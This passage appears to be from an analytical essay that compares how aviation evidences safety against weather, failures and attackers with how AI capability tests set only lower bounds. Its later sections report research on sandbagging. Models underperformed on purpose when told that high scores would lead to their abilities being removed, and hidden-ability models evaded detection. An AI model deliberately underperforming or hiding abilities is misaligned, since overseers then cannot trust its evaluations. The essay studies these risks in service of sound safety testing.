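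a thousand times worse. The maintenance records need not look any different. Outages in storms would account for one flight hour in 20,000, and if outages in calm air account for another one in 20,000, the total is still one in 10,000. An analyst who looked only at the average would have no reason to doubt the first answer.

The FAA therefore applies its independence requirement to weather too, so applicants must account for any connection between a weather condition and a failure. It also generally rejects designs in which one failure plus bad weather causes a catastrophe, unless the weather condition is "extremely remote". A limit gust, at 10⁻⁵ per hour, is too common to qualify. So if a single broken part could disable the system, a maker usually could not rely on the first calculation, even if the failure and the weather were completely independent.

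### Roselawn

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184, an ATR 72 turboprop, was circling near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land in Chicago. It was flying through freezing drizzle, with drops far larger than those in Appendix C. The aircraft had inflatable rubber boots along the front edges of its wings to break off ice, but the large drops ran back past them before freezing and left a ridge of ice in front of the ailerons. When the wing's angle to the air increased, the disturbed flow behind the ridge pulled an aileron out of position. The aircraft rolled over and dived into a field, killing all 68 people on board.

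The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the ice ridge for the loss of control. It also criticised ATR for not passing on enough of what it had learned from earlier incidents, and the French and US regulators for their oversight. French investigators disputed much of this and put more weight on the crew's conduct. At least one earlier event had given a clear warning, when a smaller ATR rolled unexpectedly in icing near Mosinee, Wisconsin, in 1988.

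Engineers reproduced the ridge by flying an ATR 72 behind a tanker aircraft that sprayed water. ATR then fitted larger boots, and the FAA restricted flight in freezing drizzle and rain. The FAA published the general rule in November 2014, twenty years after the crash, and applied it only to aircraft that weigh less than 60,000 pounds or have controls that the airflow can push back against the pilot. Makers can get approval for all or part of Appendix O, or show that the crew can detect the large drops and leave safely.

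Large-drop icing is fairly common. At the FAA's accepted rate of one encounter in 100 flight hours, a fleet flying 3 million hours a year would encounter it 30,000 times. The old icing envelope left it out partly because the measurements behind it summarised each cloud by an average droplet size, which can hide a small share of much bigger drops. More hours of the same measurements would not have closed this gap. The gap was also easier to overlook because most aircraft flew through such conditions unharmed.

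### The A320 and the flipped bit

A more recent case concerns particles from space. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose suddenly dropped. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes NTSB records. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Regulators ordered airlines to change the software or computers on about 6,000 affected A320-family aircraft before their next flight. The order disrupted travel worldwide.

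A fast particle can strike a memory chip and turn a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Engineers call this a single event upset, or a bit flip. The suspect component was the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which moves control surfaces on the wings and tail.

The Sun now seems unlikely to be the cause. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar data centre, reports that no burst of solar protons was under way that day. A cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more plausible, and those arrive all the time. But that explanation rests on eliminating other causes. The ELAC's manufacturer found no physical damage when it examined the computers, according to New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026), and Airbus engineers ruled out the other causes they considered. A flipped bit disappears when the computer overwrites it, so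 there may be no direct evidence left to find.

The official documents are more tentative about the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator issued in July, calls a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident bureau BEA, adds that the dive probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to another. The NTSB's final report was still pending in August 2026.

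There is better reason to suspect the software version, because the directive bans the L104 standard and allows airlines to return to its predecessor, L103+. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that avionics normally survive bit flips because several channels vote on each result and programmers can store three copies of critical values. Daniels, a software safety engineer, used both methods on the Airbus A380's landing gear. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check, but calls this a guess. If the guess is correct, a design change made the aircraft vulnerable to an ordinary, well-known natural hazard.

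Faulty sensors can also produce bad data. In 2008 an Airbus A330, Qantas Flight 72, dived over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. According to SIDC, a faulty sensor unit had sent false spikes, and two of them about 1.2 seconds apart led the flight computers to act as if the aircraft were stalling. A check that rejects implausible values works whether they come from a sensor or a cosmic ray, so it can protect against causes that nobody has listed.

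Solar storms remain a gap in the evidence, although one probably did not cause the JetBlue dive. During a storm on 11 November 2025, balloon instruments measured nearly ten times the usual radiation at cruising height, and memory errors may have reached about 60 per hour per gigabyte. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of unprotected memory would have a bit flip about every 17 hours. The storm was only a fraction as strong as one in 1956. SIDC also mentions events far larger than the 1956 storm that occur once every 1,000 to 10,000 years, but systematic measurements began only in the 1940s.

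A study led by the University of Surrey found that aviation's safety frameworks fail to account for extreme radiation (BBC Sky at Night Magazine, *The Sun's fury could spoil your next holiday*, 2026). Researchers have also proposed a radiation scale that airlines could use to decide when to monitor, reroute or ground flights (Thompson, *The Sun Doesn't Care About Your Flight Schedule*, 2026). An average per flight hour describes this hazard poorly because a solar storm, unlike a gust, can affect hundreds of aircraft in the same hour, many of them running the same software.

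### Is the air getting rougher?

Basing a design gust on old records assumes the atmosphere has not changed much since. Prosser, Williams and colleagues tested this in *Evidence for Large Increases in Clear-Air Turbulence Over the Past Four Decades* (2023). Clear-air turbulence occurs away from storm clouds, often near the jet stream, and gives pilots little warning. They estimated that severe clear-air turbulence at a typical point over the North Atlantic rose from 17.7 hours in 1979 to 27.4 hours in 2020, an increase of 55%.

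They used a reconstruction of past winds, which combines old observations with a weather model, to calculate where turbulence was likely. They did not count jolts to aircraft. Foudad and colleagues compared several such reconstructions in 2024 and found clearer increases over North Africa, the Middle East and East Asia than over the North Atlantic. An increase in some regions seems likely, but its size over any one route is much less certain. Injury counts don't settle how much turbulence has increased either, because they also depend on traffic, forecasts and seat belts. New York magazine cites an average of only 24 people a year injured by turbulence in the United States.

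Even if limit gusts became 55% more common, the effect on the wing would be manageable. The rate in the load-relief example would rise from 1 to 1.55 in a billion. On the invented gust curve, where a gust ten times rarer is 10 feet per second stronger, the once-in-70,000-hour gust would increase from 50 to about 52 feet per second. The safety factor of 1.5 allows for a much larger increase. Thunderstorms cause many of the worst gusts and may follow a different trend, but regulators can update the reference speeds as new records come in.

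The weather can produce both slow drift of this kind and omissions like the one behind Roselawn, though drift is much easier to handle. But the weather does not change in response to weaknesses in a design. The drops did not get larger because ATR fitted larger boots, and a storm is no more likely to arrive because a load-relief system has failed, whereas an attacker who knew about the failure could choose to strike then. Engineers can therefore repair the aircraft and keep using the frequencies they already measured.

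## What does aviation do about people who attack aircraft?

The one-in-a-billion target does not cover attackers. The FAA counts even baggage fires as external events, but not "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Regulators deal with attackers under separate rules, most of which call for a different kind of evidence.

### Nature and an opponent

The mathematician Norbert Wiener explained the difference in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) with two devils from early theology. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who will use any trick to win. The Augustinian devil is only the disorder of the world and people's ignorance of it. It may take great ingenuity to understand, but it does not then change its behaviour to defeat them. Wiener thought that scientists face only the Augustinian devil. Nature does not exploit physicists' mistakes, so their best moments decide how good their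 work is, whereas chess players' worst moments matter more because their opponents will punish any slip.

Like physicists, engineers who design bird-strike tests do not face an opponent who looks for weaknesses. They may take years to find the right test, but birds do not target the engine types that barely passed.

Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, two computer scientists at Cambridge, described the problem of designing against an attacker in "Programming Satan's Computer" (1995). They studied cryptographic protocols, which are exchanges of messages that let computers prove their identities to each other. A protocol may have only two to five messages and ought to be easy to get right, yet researchers kept finding errors in well-known ones years after publication. Most engineers guard against random failures, but protocol designers have to assume that an opponent controls the network and can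 alter any message. The paper compares this to programming a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment.

Needham knew this from experience. He and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978, and in 1995 Gavin Lowe found that a dishonest participant could use it to impersonate someone else. Random faults would almost never have exposed the flaw, because the attack needs particular messages in a particular order.

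Such an opponent also ruins the earlier calculation about gusts. In that invented example, a system that relieves the load on the wing was out of action for one flight hour in 10,000. Limit gusts arrived at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the product was 10⁻⁹. Now suppose an attacker plants software that switches the system off whenever its sensors detect a limit gust. The chance that the system is out when the gust arrives is then 1, and wings break at a rate of

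1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

With the planted software, a fleet flying 3 million hours a year would lose about 30 aircraft a year instead of one every 330 years. The software would add only a few seconds of outage in 100,000 hours, so the maintenance records would still show one hour of outage in 10,000.

Another attacker might be unable to tamper with the system but able to wait until it is out of action, which in the same fleet happens for about 300 flight hours a year. Someone who could read the maintenance records and imitate the load of a limit gust, perhaps by feeding false data to the flight controls, would only have to do so during one of those hours. The second factor in the multiplication is then no longer a frequency, because it depends on whether such a person exists, what they know and what they want. An aircraft maker cannot measure any of these.

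Extra redundancy may not help much either. Against random failures, adding a second load-relief system that also doesn't work for one hour in 10,000 would cut the rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹³. But if both systems run the same software, an attacker who can corrupt one can probably corrupt the other.

Under the FAA's rule on independence, the two failures would then count as one, because an attacker who can cause both is a clear common cause. The FAA excludes sabotage from this analysis. If it didn't, many designs that now pass would probably fail.

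### Keeping attackers off the aircraft

The oldest response is to stop attackers before they board. In January 1973 US airlines began searching all passengers and their hand luggage. Hijacking attempts on US aircraft fell from around thirty in 1972 to one or two in 1973. Part of the fall may be due to an agreement between the United States and Cuba, a favourite destination of hijackers, to return or prosecute them.

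Later attackers found ways round the searches. In 1988 a bomb in a checked suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Others hid explosives in shoes (2001), planned to carry liquid explosives in drink bottles (2006) and sewed explosives into underwear (2009). The authorities changed the searches after each of these attacks and plots. Because attackers adapt in this way, past frequencies are little use for predicting what they will do. For example, the number of shoe bombs before 2001 was no guide to the number afterwards.

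It is also hard to say how well the searches work. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a July report from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, states that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) provides security for more than 440 US airports. In fiscal year 2024, TSA inspectors found that 91.8% of airlines operating from those airports complied with security standards. That figure measures whether airlines follow the procedures, not whether the procedures stop anyone.

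In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The test was evidence of a serious weakness, but nobody could use it to calculate a real attacker's chance of success or the rate of successful attacks. The testers knew the procedures well and risked nothing if caught, while the fear of capture presumably deters many real attackers.

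Airlines' only defence against some attackers is to avoid the airspace those attackers can reach. No airliner can survive a large anti-aircraft missile like the one that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014.

### Building for a standard attacker

Some attackers will get on board anyway, so section 25.795 of the US design rules specifies how well the aircraft must resist them. The FAA adopted the standard for cockpit doors in January 2002, four months after hijackers took over four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The door and the walls around the cockpit must withstand a blow of 300 joules, roughly the energy of an 80-kilogram person running into them at 2.7 metres per second. The door must also resist a steady 250-pound pull on its handle, and the door and walls must stop most handgun bullets.

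In 2008 the FAA added requirements about bombs for new designs of larger airliners. The maker has to designate a "least risk bomb location", where the crew can put a suspicious object so that an explosion would do the least damage to vital structure and systems. Systems that back each other up must also be far enough apart that one explosion is unlikely to destroy both. The rule expresses this distance as a sphere of diameter

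D = 2√(H/π)

where H is the area of a hole in the fuselage that the aircraft must be able to survive. A round hole of that area has exactly this diameter. H need not exceed 20 square feet, so D need not exceed about 5.05 feet. Wherever engineers imagine placing such a sphere in the cabin or hold, it must not reach both systems, unless it is impracticable to separate them that far.

These are fixed threats, and a maker can test a door against 300 joules much as it tests an engine against a four-pound bird. But engineers chose the design gust partly because they knew how often aircraft meet one, while the 300-joule figure is not based on any such frequency. A successful test is evidence that the door will withstand that blow, but not of how often attackers will get in, because they can bring better tools or avoid the door altogether.

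An attacker may also already be inside the cockpit. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out and flew the Airbus A320 into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain tried to break down the cockpit door but could not. A stronger door would have made no difference, so regulators turned to procedures and medical checks. EASA recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. A year later, it relaxed this to let airlines decide after assessing their own risks.

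### Rules for electronic attack

The FAA began writing rules about electronic attack with the Boeing 787, whose networks had new connections to the outside. It issued special conditions for the 787 in December 2007 (Federal Register, *Special Conditions*, 2007). For the Boeing 747-8, the agency explained that its existing safety assessment techniques "do not address potential security vulnerabilities" (Federal Register, 2010).

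The special conditions generally require the maker to isolate the aircraft's systems or protect them from unauthorised access, to prevent malicious and accidental changes to anything necessary for safe operation, and to give airlines procedures for maintaining the protection. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) counts 68 sets of cybersecurity conditions from 2013 to 2022, each of which took about 170 hours of staff time.

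That document is a proposal to replace most of these individual rules with a general one. The general rule would require makers to protect airliners against intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI), the regulators' term for a deliberate electronic attack on aircraft systems. The definition covers malicious software and the misuse of connections, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming. The FAA leaves physical sabotage, such as contaminating the fuel or cutting wires, to other agencies.

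In July 2020 Europe adopted a general rule, EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 25*, which requires the manufacturer to show that it has identified, assessed and, where necessary, reduced the security risks. The rule covers only risks to the aircraft's safety. If someone could steal passengers' credit card details through the cabin payment system, EASA would leave that to the airline and the manufacturer.

The FAA appears not to have published a final version of the American rule by early December 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a blog post from June, notes that the agency had not yet sent one to the White House budget office for approval, and GAO still described the rule as a proposal in July. Meanwhile, the FAA continues to issue special conditions case by case. The Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2026), for example, covers Honeywell's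 changes to the Boeing 757-200. The delay matters less than it might because the FAA intends the general rule to set the same requirements as the special conditions.

### Evidence about difficulty

US and European regulators accept two industry standards, DO-326A for the process and DO-356A for the methods, as a way to meet these requirements. DO-326A now has a successor, DO-326B, which EUROCAE's *Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (2026) refers to. EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18* (2020) sets out the main steps.

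A manufacturer first identifies what an attacker might want to reach and every path to it. Each threat scenario describes a path, the weaknesses along it and the effect on the aircraft. For the invented load-relief system, one path might run from a mechanic's laptop, through the port for loading software, to the computer that moves the ailerons. The worst result is a broken wing, so the severity is catastrophic.

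The maker then grades how difficult the attack would be with the existing protections. The grade depends on factors such as the expertise, equipment, time and access an attacker would need. Putting the port behind a locked panel makes the attack a little harder. Programming the computer to reject any software without the maker's digital signature, a code that nobody can feasibly forge without a secret key, makes it much harder. How well the signature protects the computer depends on how well the maker protects the key.

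Under EASA's guidance, risk combines the severity of the effect with the difficulty of the attack. If any risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer adds protection and reassesses until all remaining risks are acceptable. The threshold depends on the aircraft. A threat with a potentially "major" effect, two grades below catastrophic, may be unacceptable on an airliner but acceptable on a large helicopter.

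Testers then try to defeat the protection. DO-356A calls this refutation, and it is close to what AI developers call red-teaming. An ordinary test of the load-relief computer would check that it accepts properly signed software, while a refutation test would check whether it also accepts software it should reject, such as a damaged file, a file with a signature copied from another program, or an old version with a known flaw. EASA asks for testing from an adversary's point of view "when necessary", alongside analysis, inspections and reviews.

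According to GAO, FAA engineers examine the aircraft's architecture and the maker's risk assessment, and approve the test plans. The maker then builds a prototype with all its systems in place and tests whether the protections work as intended.

Security work continues after approval. If an aircraft's protection depends on what the airline does, the airline must have a network security programme that controls access to the aircraft's systems and software and sets out how staff should respond to an attack. EASA expects makers to consider whether a fault reported in service might have been caused by an attack, and to assess threats that nobody foresaw during certification.

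In February 2026 the FAA published an order, *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026), that requires locking features on certain network interfaces in two Bombardier business jet models. The National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) says the locks are meant to prevent unauthorised access, and that Canada's regulator had acted in January 2025.

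Security evidence needs this upkeep because it can go out of date without any change to the aircraft. A new 777 wing should break at about the same load as the one Boeing tested in 1995, but an attack can become much easier as soon as somebody publishes the method. In August 2026, *Researchers Demonstrate 60-Second 737 Avionics Attack* (Ryan, 2026) reported on a proof-of-concept device that could alter a Boeing 737's flight-management data after brief physical access to the aircraft. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack is possible, but not of how often anyone will do it. The attack also does not fit neatly under either of two sets of rules, since the attacker needs physical access but does the damage electronically.

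### Why there is no failure rate

The FAA asks applicants to consider the likelihood that someone will exploit a weakness. But the EASA guidance grades how difficult an attack is, without setting a number of attacks per flight hour. AIN's *EASA Issues Second Proposal Aviation Cybersecurity* (2019) reports EASA's concern that cyberattacks are no longer just random events, because people with "a malicious intent" can exploit existing flaws.

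The service record cannot supply a rate of attacks either. GAO knows of no reported successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronic systems that control, monitor and operate an aircraft. But a long record without attacks gives little assurance about next year, because attackers can change the rate whenever they find a better method or a stronger motive. An average per flight hour would also hide the possibility that attacks, like solar storms, could harm hundreds of aircraft on the same day.

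How difficult an attack is can be investigated more easily, because testers can attempt it and record what it took. The result still depends on their skill and how long they try. EASA wants the assessment to end with systems that have no "identifiable vulnerabilities", or only ones that nobody can exploit to cause an unacceptable effect, but whether a vulnerability is identifiable depends partly on who is looking for it.

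Aviation therefore accepts a weaker claim about attackers than about gusts. A manufacturer argues that natural hazards and random failures are not expected to cause a catastrophe in the whole life of the fleet, but for electronic attacks it argues only that it has looked for ways in and made the dangerous ones hard enough. When regulators could no longer assume that there were no attackers, they changed the kind of evidence they required rather than tightening the probability limit from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰. They do not enter the grade for an attack's difficulty in the fault tree as if it were a probability.

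It is harder to tell how well this works. There are no known attacks on avionics, which is encouraging, but that may be as much because few capable people want to bring down airliners as because the protections work. Satellite navigation is more worrying because interference with it is already common.

### Jamming and spoofing

A GPS receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. The signals arrive at about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, so weak that a modest transmitter can jam them by drowning them out. Spoofing means sending false signals that the receiver accepts as real. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a copy that arrives one microsecond late makes the satellite seem 300 metres further away. By adjusting several signals together, a spoofer can make an aircraft's receiver report almost any position. The ordinary civilian GPS signal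 includes nothing that lets a receiver verify who sent it.

Much of the interference comes from armed forces trying to stop drones and missiles, and airliners fly through it. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 by August. Poland, Sweden, Finland and the three Baltic states told the UN's aviation agency that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in their region in the first four months of 2025, or about 1,000 a day. The Swedish Transport Agency received 733 reports of interference between January and late August 2025, up from 55 in all of 2023. These totals are not comparable, because some count flights and others count reports, but they all indicate a large problem.

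Spoofing can also disable other safeguards. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. With a false position, it may sound a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is cruising at 35,000 feet. Some receivers do not recover after the aircraft leaves the spoofed area, so false warnings can continue until the approach to an airport hours later. Crews who have heard several false warnings may switch the system off or hesitate when a warning is real. A second GPS receiver on the same aircraft is little help, since the false signal reaches both.

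The regulators' definitions do not fit this hazard well. The FAA's definition of external events includes the condition of navigation services but excludes intentional acts. Its proposed rule on electronic attack lists GPS data as a possible source of vulnerability but excludes jamming. Military jamming aimed at drones is intentional, even though airliners are not the target. For a passing airliner, it is in some ways like bad weather, because it has known hotspots that pilots can avoid. But the hotspots move with wars, and the jammers' operators can change their methods.

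In its September report, also titled *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), GAO found that the FAA had identified jamming, spoofing and related threats but had not finished assessing the risks or how to reduce them. The FAA also had no defined way to detect all of these threats in real time, so it may not have had enough information to decide which to deal with first.

GAO also found weaknesses in the text messages that pilots and air traffic controllers exchange. Because encryption and checks on the sender's identity are limited, an attacker could intercept messages or send false ones, such as a fake cancellation of a flight's clearance. The report makes nine recommendations, and the Department of Transportation agreed with all of them.

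In the meantime, crews can fall back on equipment that does not use GPS. Inertial systems estimate the aircraft's position from its own movements, but on some aircraft GPS also corrects them, so a false GPS signal can make their estimate wrong too. The FAA is also keeping a reduced network of ground radio beacons. It is intended to ensure that an aircraft that loses GPS is within 100 nautical miles of an airport where it can land without GPS. This backup does not depend on any estimate of how often people jam GPS. If the signal is spoofed, though, pilots have to realise that the position on their screen is wrong before they know to use the backup.

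## Can testing find the limit of what an AI model can do?

The slowest speed at which an airliner can stay in level flight is a property of its design. The wings have to carry the weight W, and a wing of a given shape has a greatest lift coefficient, C_max, which it reaches just before it stalls. Setting lift equal to weight gives the minimum speed:

V = √(2W ÷ (ρ × S × C_max))

The minimum speed for level flight at sea level is about 57 metres per second for an aircraft that weighs 600,000 newtons and has 120 square metres of wing and a C_max of 2.5. A good pilot can fly closer to that speed than a poor one, but no pilot can stay level below it. To lower it, the maker has to change the wing or the weight.

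AI developers have no such equation. They set a model tasks and count how many it completes, and the count depends on elicitation: the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that testers use to bring out what the model can do. If the model completes a task, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have set it up badly. They can only ever try some of the possible set-ups, so

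best score over the set-ups tried ≤ best score over all possible set-ups.

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, provided the model did not cheat. It might find the answers online, for instance, so careful testers block the pages that contain them. A few successes are enough to show that a model has a dangerous skill, but to show that it lacks one, testers need some reason to believe that no untried set-up would do much better.

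*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave an early estimate of how much better a model might do with a set-up that testers hadn't tried. It surveyed techniques applied to finished models, such as teaching them to use a web browser, and estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Where a technique involved further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original. The multiples are rough because the survey converted published results and ran no new experiments, but more direct measurements have since become available.

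### The software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes on what the model needs to see, keeps a record of earlier steps and carries out the model's actions. Its effect is especially clear on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the model's performance with a human baseline.

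GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had already solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

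OpenAI obviously gains from higher scores, but ARC Prize found a similar gap when it ran the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
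| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The results on the adapted harness show that the flattening in the standard column came from the harness. In the standard column, the score rises 16 points from medium to high effort, then 4.5 points, then 3.4, which on its own could look like a model approaching its limit somewhere in the sixties. Spending doesn't explain the difference between the harnesses, since the best run on the adapted harness cost about $19,000 and the best on the standard one about $26,000.

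The gap persisted in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even the 100% is a lower bound on what the model can do, because the test has no harder games.

Mixing the two harnesses can also make progress look faster than it was. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by date, lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. GPT-6 would have scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement, but more than a third of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

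ARC Prize reasonably keeps the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. For safety testing, the higher score is the relevant one, because a criminal who uses a model need not use the standard harness.

### Computing time

Testers usually cap the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model may read and write while it works on a task. Until recently the cap made little difference, because models got stuck early and extra tokens mostly added cost. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that the cap began to matter more with models released around November 2025.

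AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular, using budgets of up to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 35% at 100 million tokens and 41% at 200 million, and the pattern doesn't show at what budget testers should stop.

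AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), expresses the effect in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the figure was about 14 hours. One of AISI's simulated networks takes an expert roughly 20 hours to break into, and no model broke in with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no successes and might have concluded that the models were far from being able to do the task.

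Counting partial progress gives earlier warning. In another AISI experiment, on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, a model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while one from February 2026 completed 9.8. Across that network and a simulated industrial control system, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the results did not plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

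More computing time does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, the scores of every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashes. Results from METR, another organisation that tests AI models, suggest that the gains may not continue for all software engineering tasks. A flat curve is some evidence of a limit, but GPT-6 Astra's scores on the standard harness had also begun to flatten.

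Some published figures deliberately understate what models can do. To track progress over time, AISI tests all models with a simple harness and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. This keeps the models comparable, and without the cap their success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. The cap also makes progress look slower. When AISI uses 50 million tokens, the trend for the past year's models is about 60% steeper.

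### Further training

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can then download the model and continue its training, so tests of the released version are a poor guide to what people could do with it.

Before OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous the larger one could become with more training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests by rewarding it for complying. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology, with a web browser. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model scored above the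 experts' baseline of about 20%.

Much of that gain came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, rather than from new knowledge. The retrained model still fell short on other tests, and it remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures even though the team had built a training set for that weakness.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

A low score can also come from sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could, for example to avoid being shut down. To do this, the model would have to recognise that it is being tested. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) called sandbagging hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it.

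In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that several models made more arithmetic mistakes after reading that high scores would lead developers to remove their arithmetic ability. The situation was artificial, but it showed that models could underperform on a test when they had a reason to.

It is difficult to detect when a model is hiding its abilities. In late 2025 AISI reported on an exercise in which one team trained several models, some of them to hide their abilities, and a second team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. Examining only the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well enough. Methods that read a model's internal activity did somewhat better, but they could also be fooled. Training the models on correct solutions restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes also raised the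 scores of models that were not hiding anything.

If further training raises a model's score, testers estimating what it can do should use the higher score, whether the model was hiding the skill or they had prompted it badly. Goemans and colleagues also recommend such training as a check, and argue that a scheming model could evade it only after a sudden, large jump in ability. They would therefore also look at whether scores rise smoothly from smaller to larger models of the same family.

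The check can fail if the solutions used in training don't suit the way the model works, or if the improvement doesn't carry over to tasks outside the training set. It also requires good solutions, which will be hardest to supply for tasks that no tester can do.

### The inability argument

A developer makes an inability argument by claiming that a model is safe because it cannot do a certain kind of harm. This is the simplest argument available in a safety case, and limited capability was also METR's main reason in October 2026 for accepting Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from its models. The developer needs an upper limit on what the model can do, but tests establish only a lower limit.

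Goemans and colleagues set out the argument using cyberattacks as an example. The developer first picks the easiest routes to serious harm. In one, a person without technical training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the model doesn't help with the easiest attacks, it is unlikely to help much with harder ones.

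The developer then chooses test tasks that resemble the attack, usually "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Experiments with people show how well untrained users and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search. These results set a threshold. If the model stays below it in every kind of test, the developer concludes that the model can't turn an untrained user into the equivalent of an apprentice.

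Testing can find the limit of what a model can do only if the testers bring out its full ability. Goemans and colleagues explicitly claim that the testers did so, and consider two ways this claim could be false. The testers may have made too little effort, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. Their assumption that there are no other ways is, in their words, "unsupported by evidence". They also warn that commercial pressure could lead testers to choose tasks on which the model does badly. They state their risk threshold in words because nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one.

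One recommendation for the most demanding cases is to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the remaining failures are genuine and further work brings diminishing returns. This is sensible, but diminishing returns are weak evidence that a limit is near. On a logarithmic curve, each extra token adds less than the one before, even though the curve never levels off. GPT-6 Astra also showed diminishing returns on the standard harness, at a score about 37 points below the one it reached on the other harness.

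Goemans and colleagues suggest that less effort may be enough when the attackers are unsophisticated. That seems right for clever harnesses and specialised training, which take skill to develop, but wrong for computing time, which an untrained person can buy. The average run in AISI's 50-million-token tests cost about $10.

### Training a model to do its worst

The OpenAI study is an attempt to address this problem, and perhaps the closest AI testing has come to loading a wing in a rig until it breaks. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that anyone assessing an open-weight release should test the ways a malicious group could feasibly modify the model. Wallace and colleagues therefore played the part of an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but not the means to build such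 a model from scratch.

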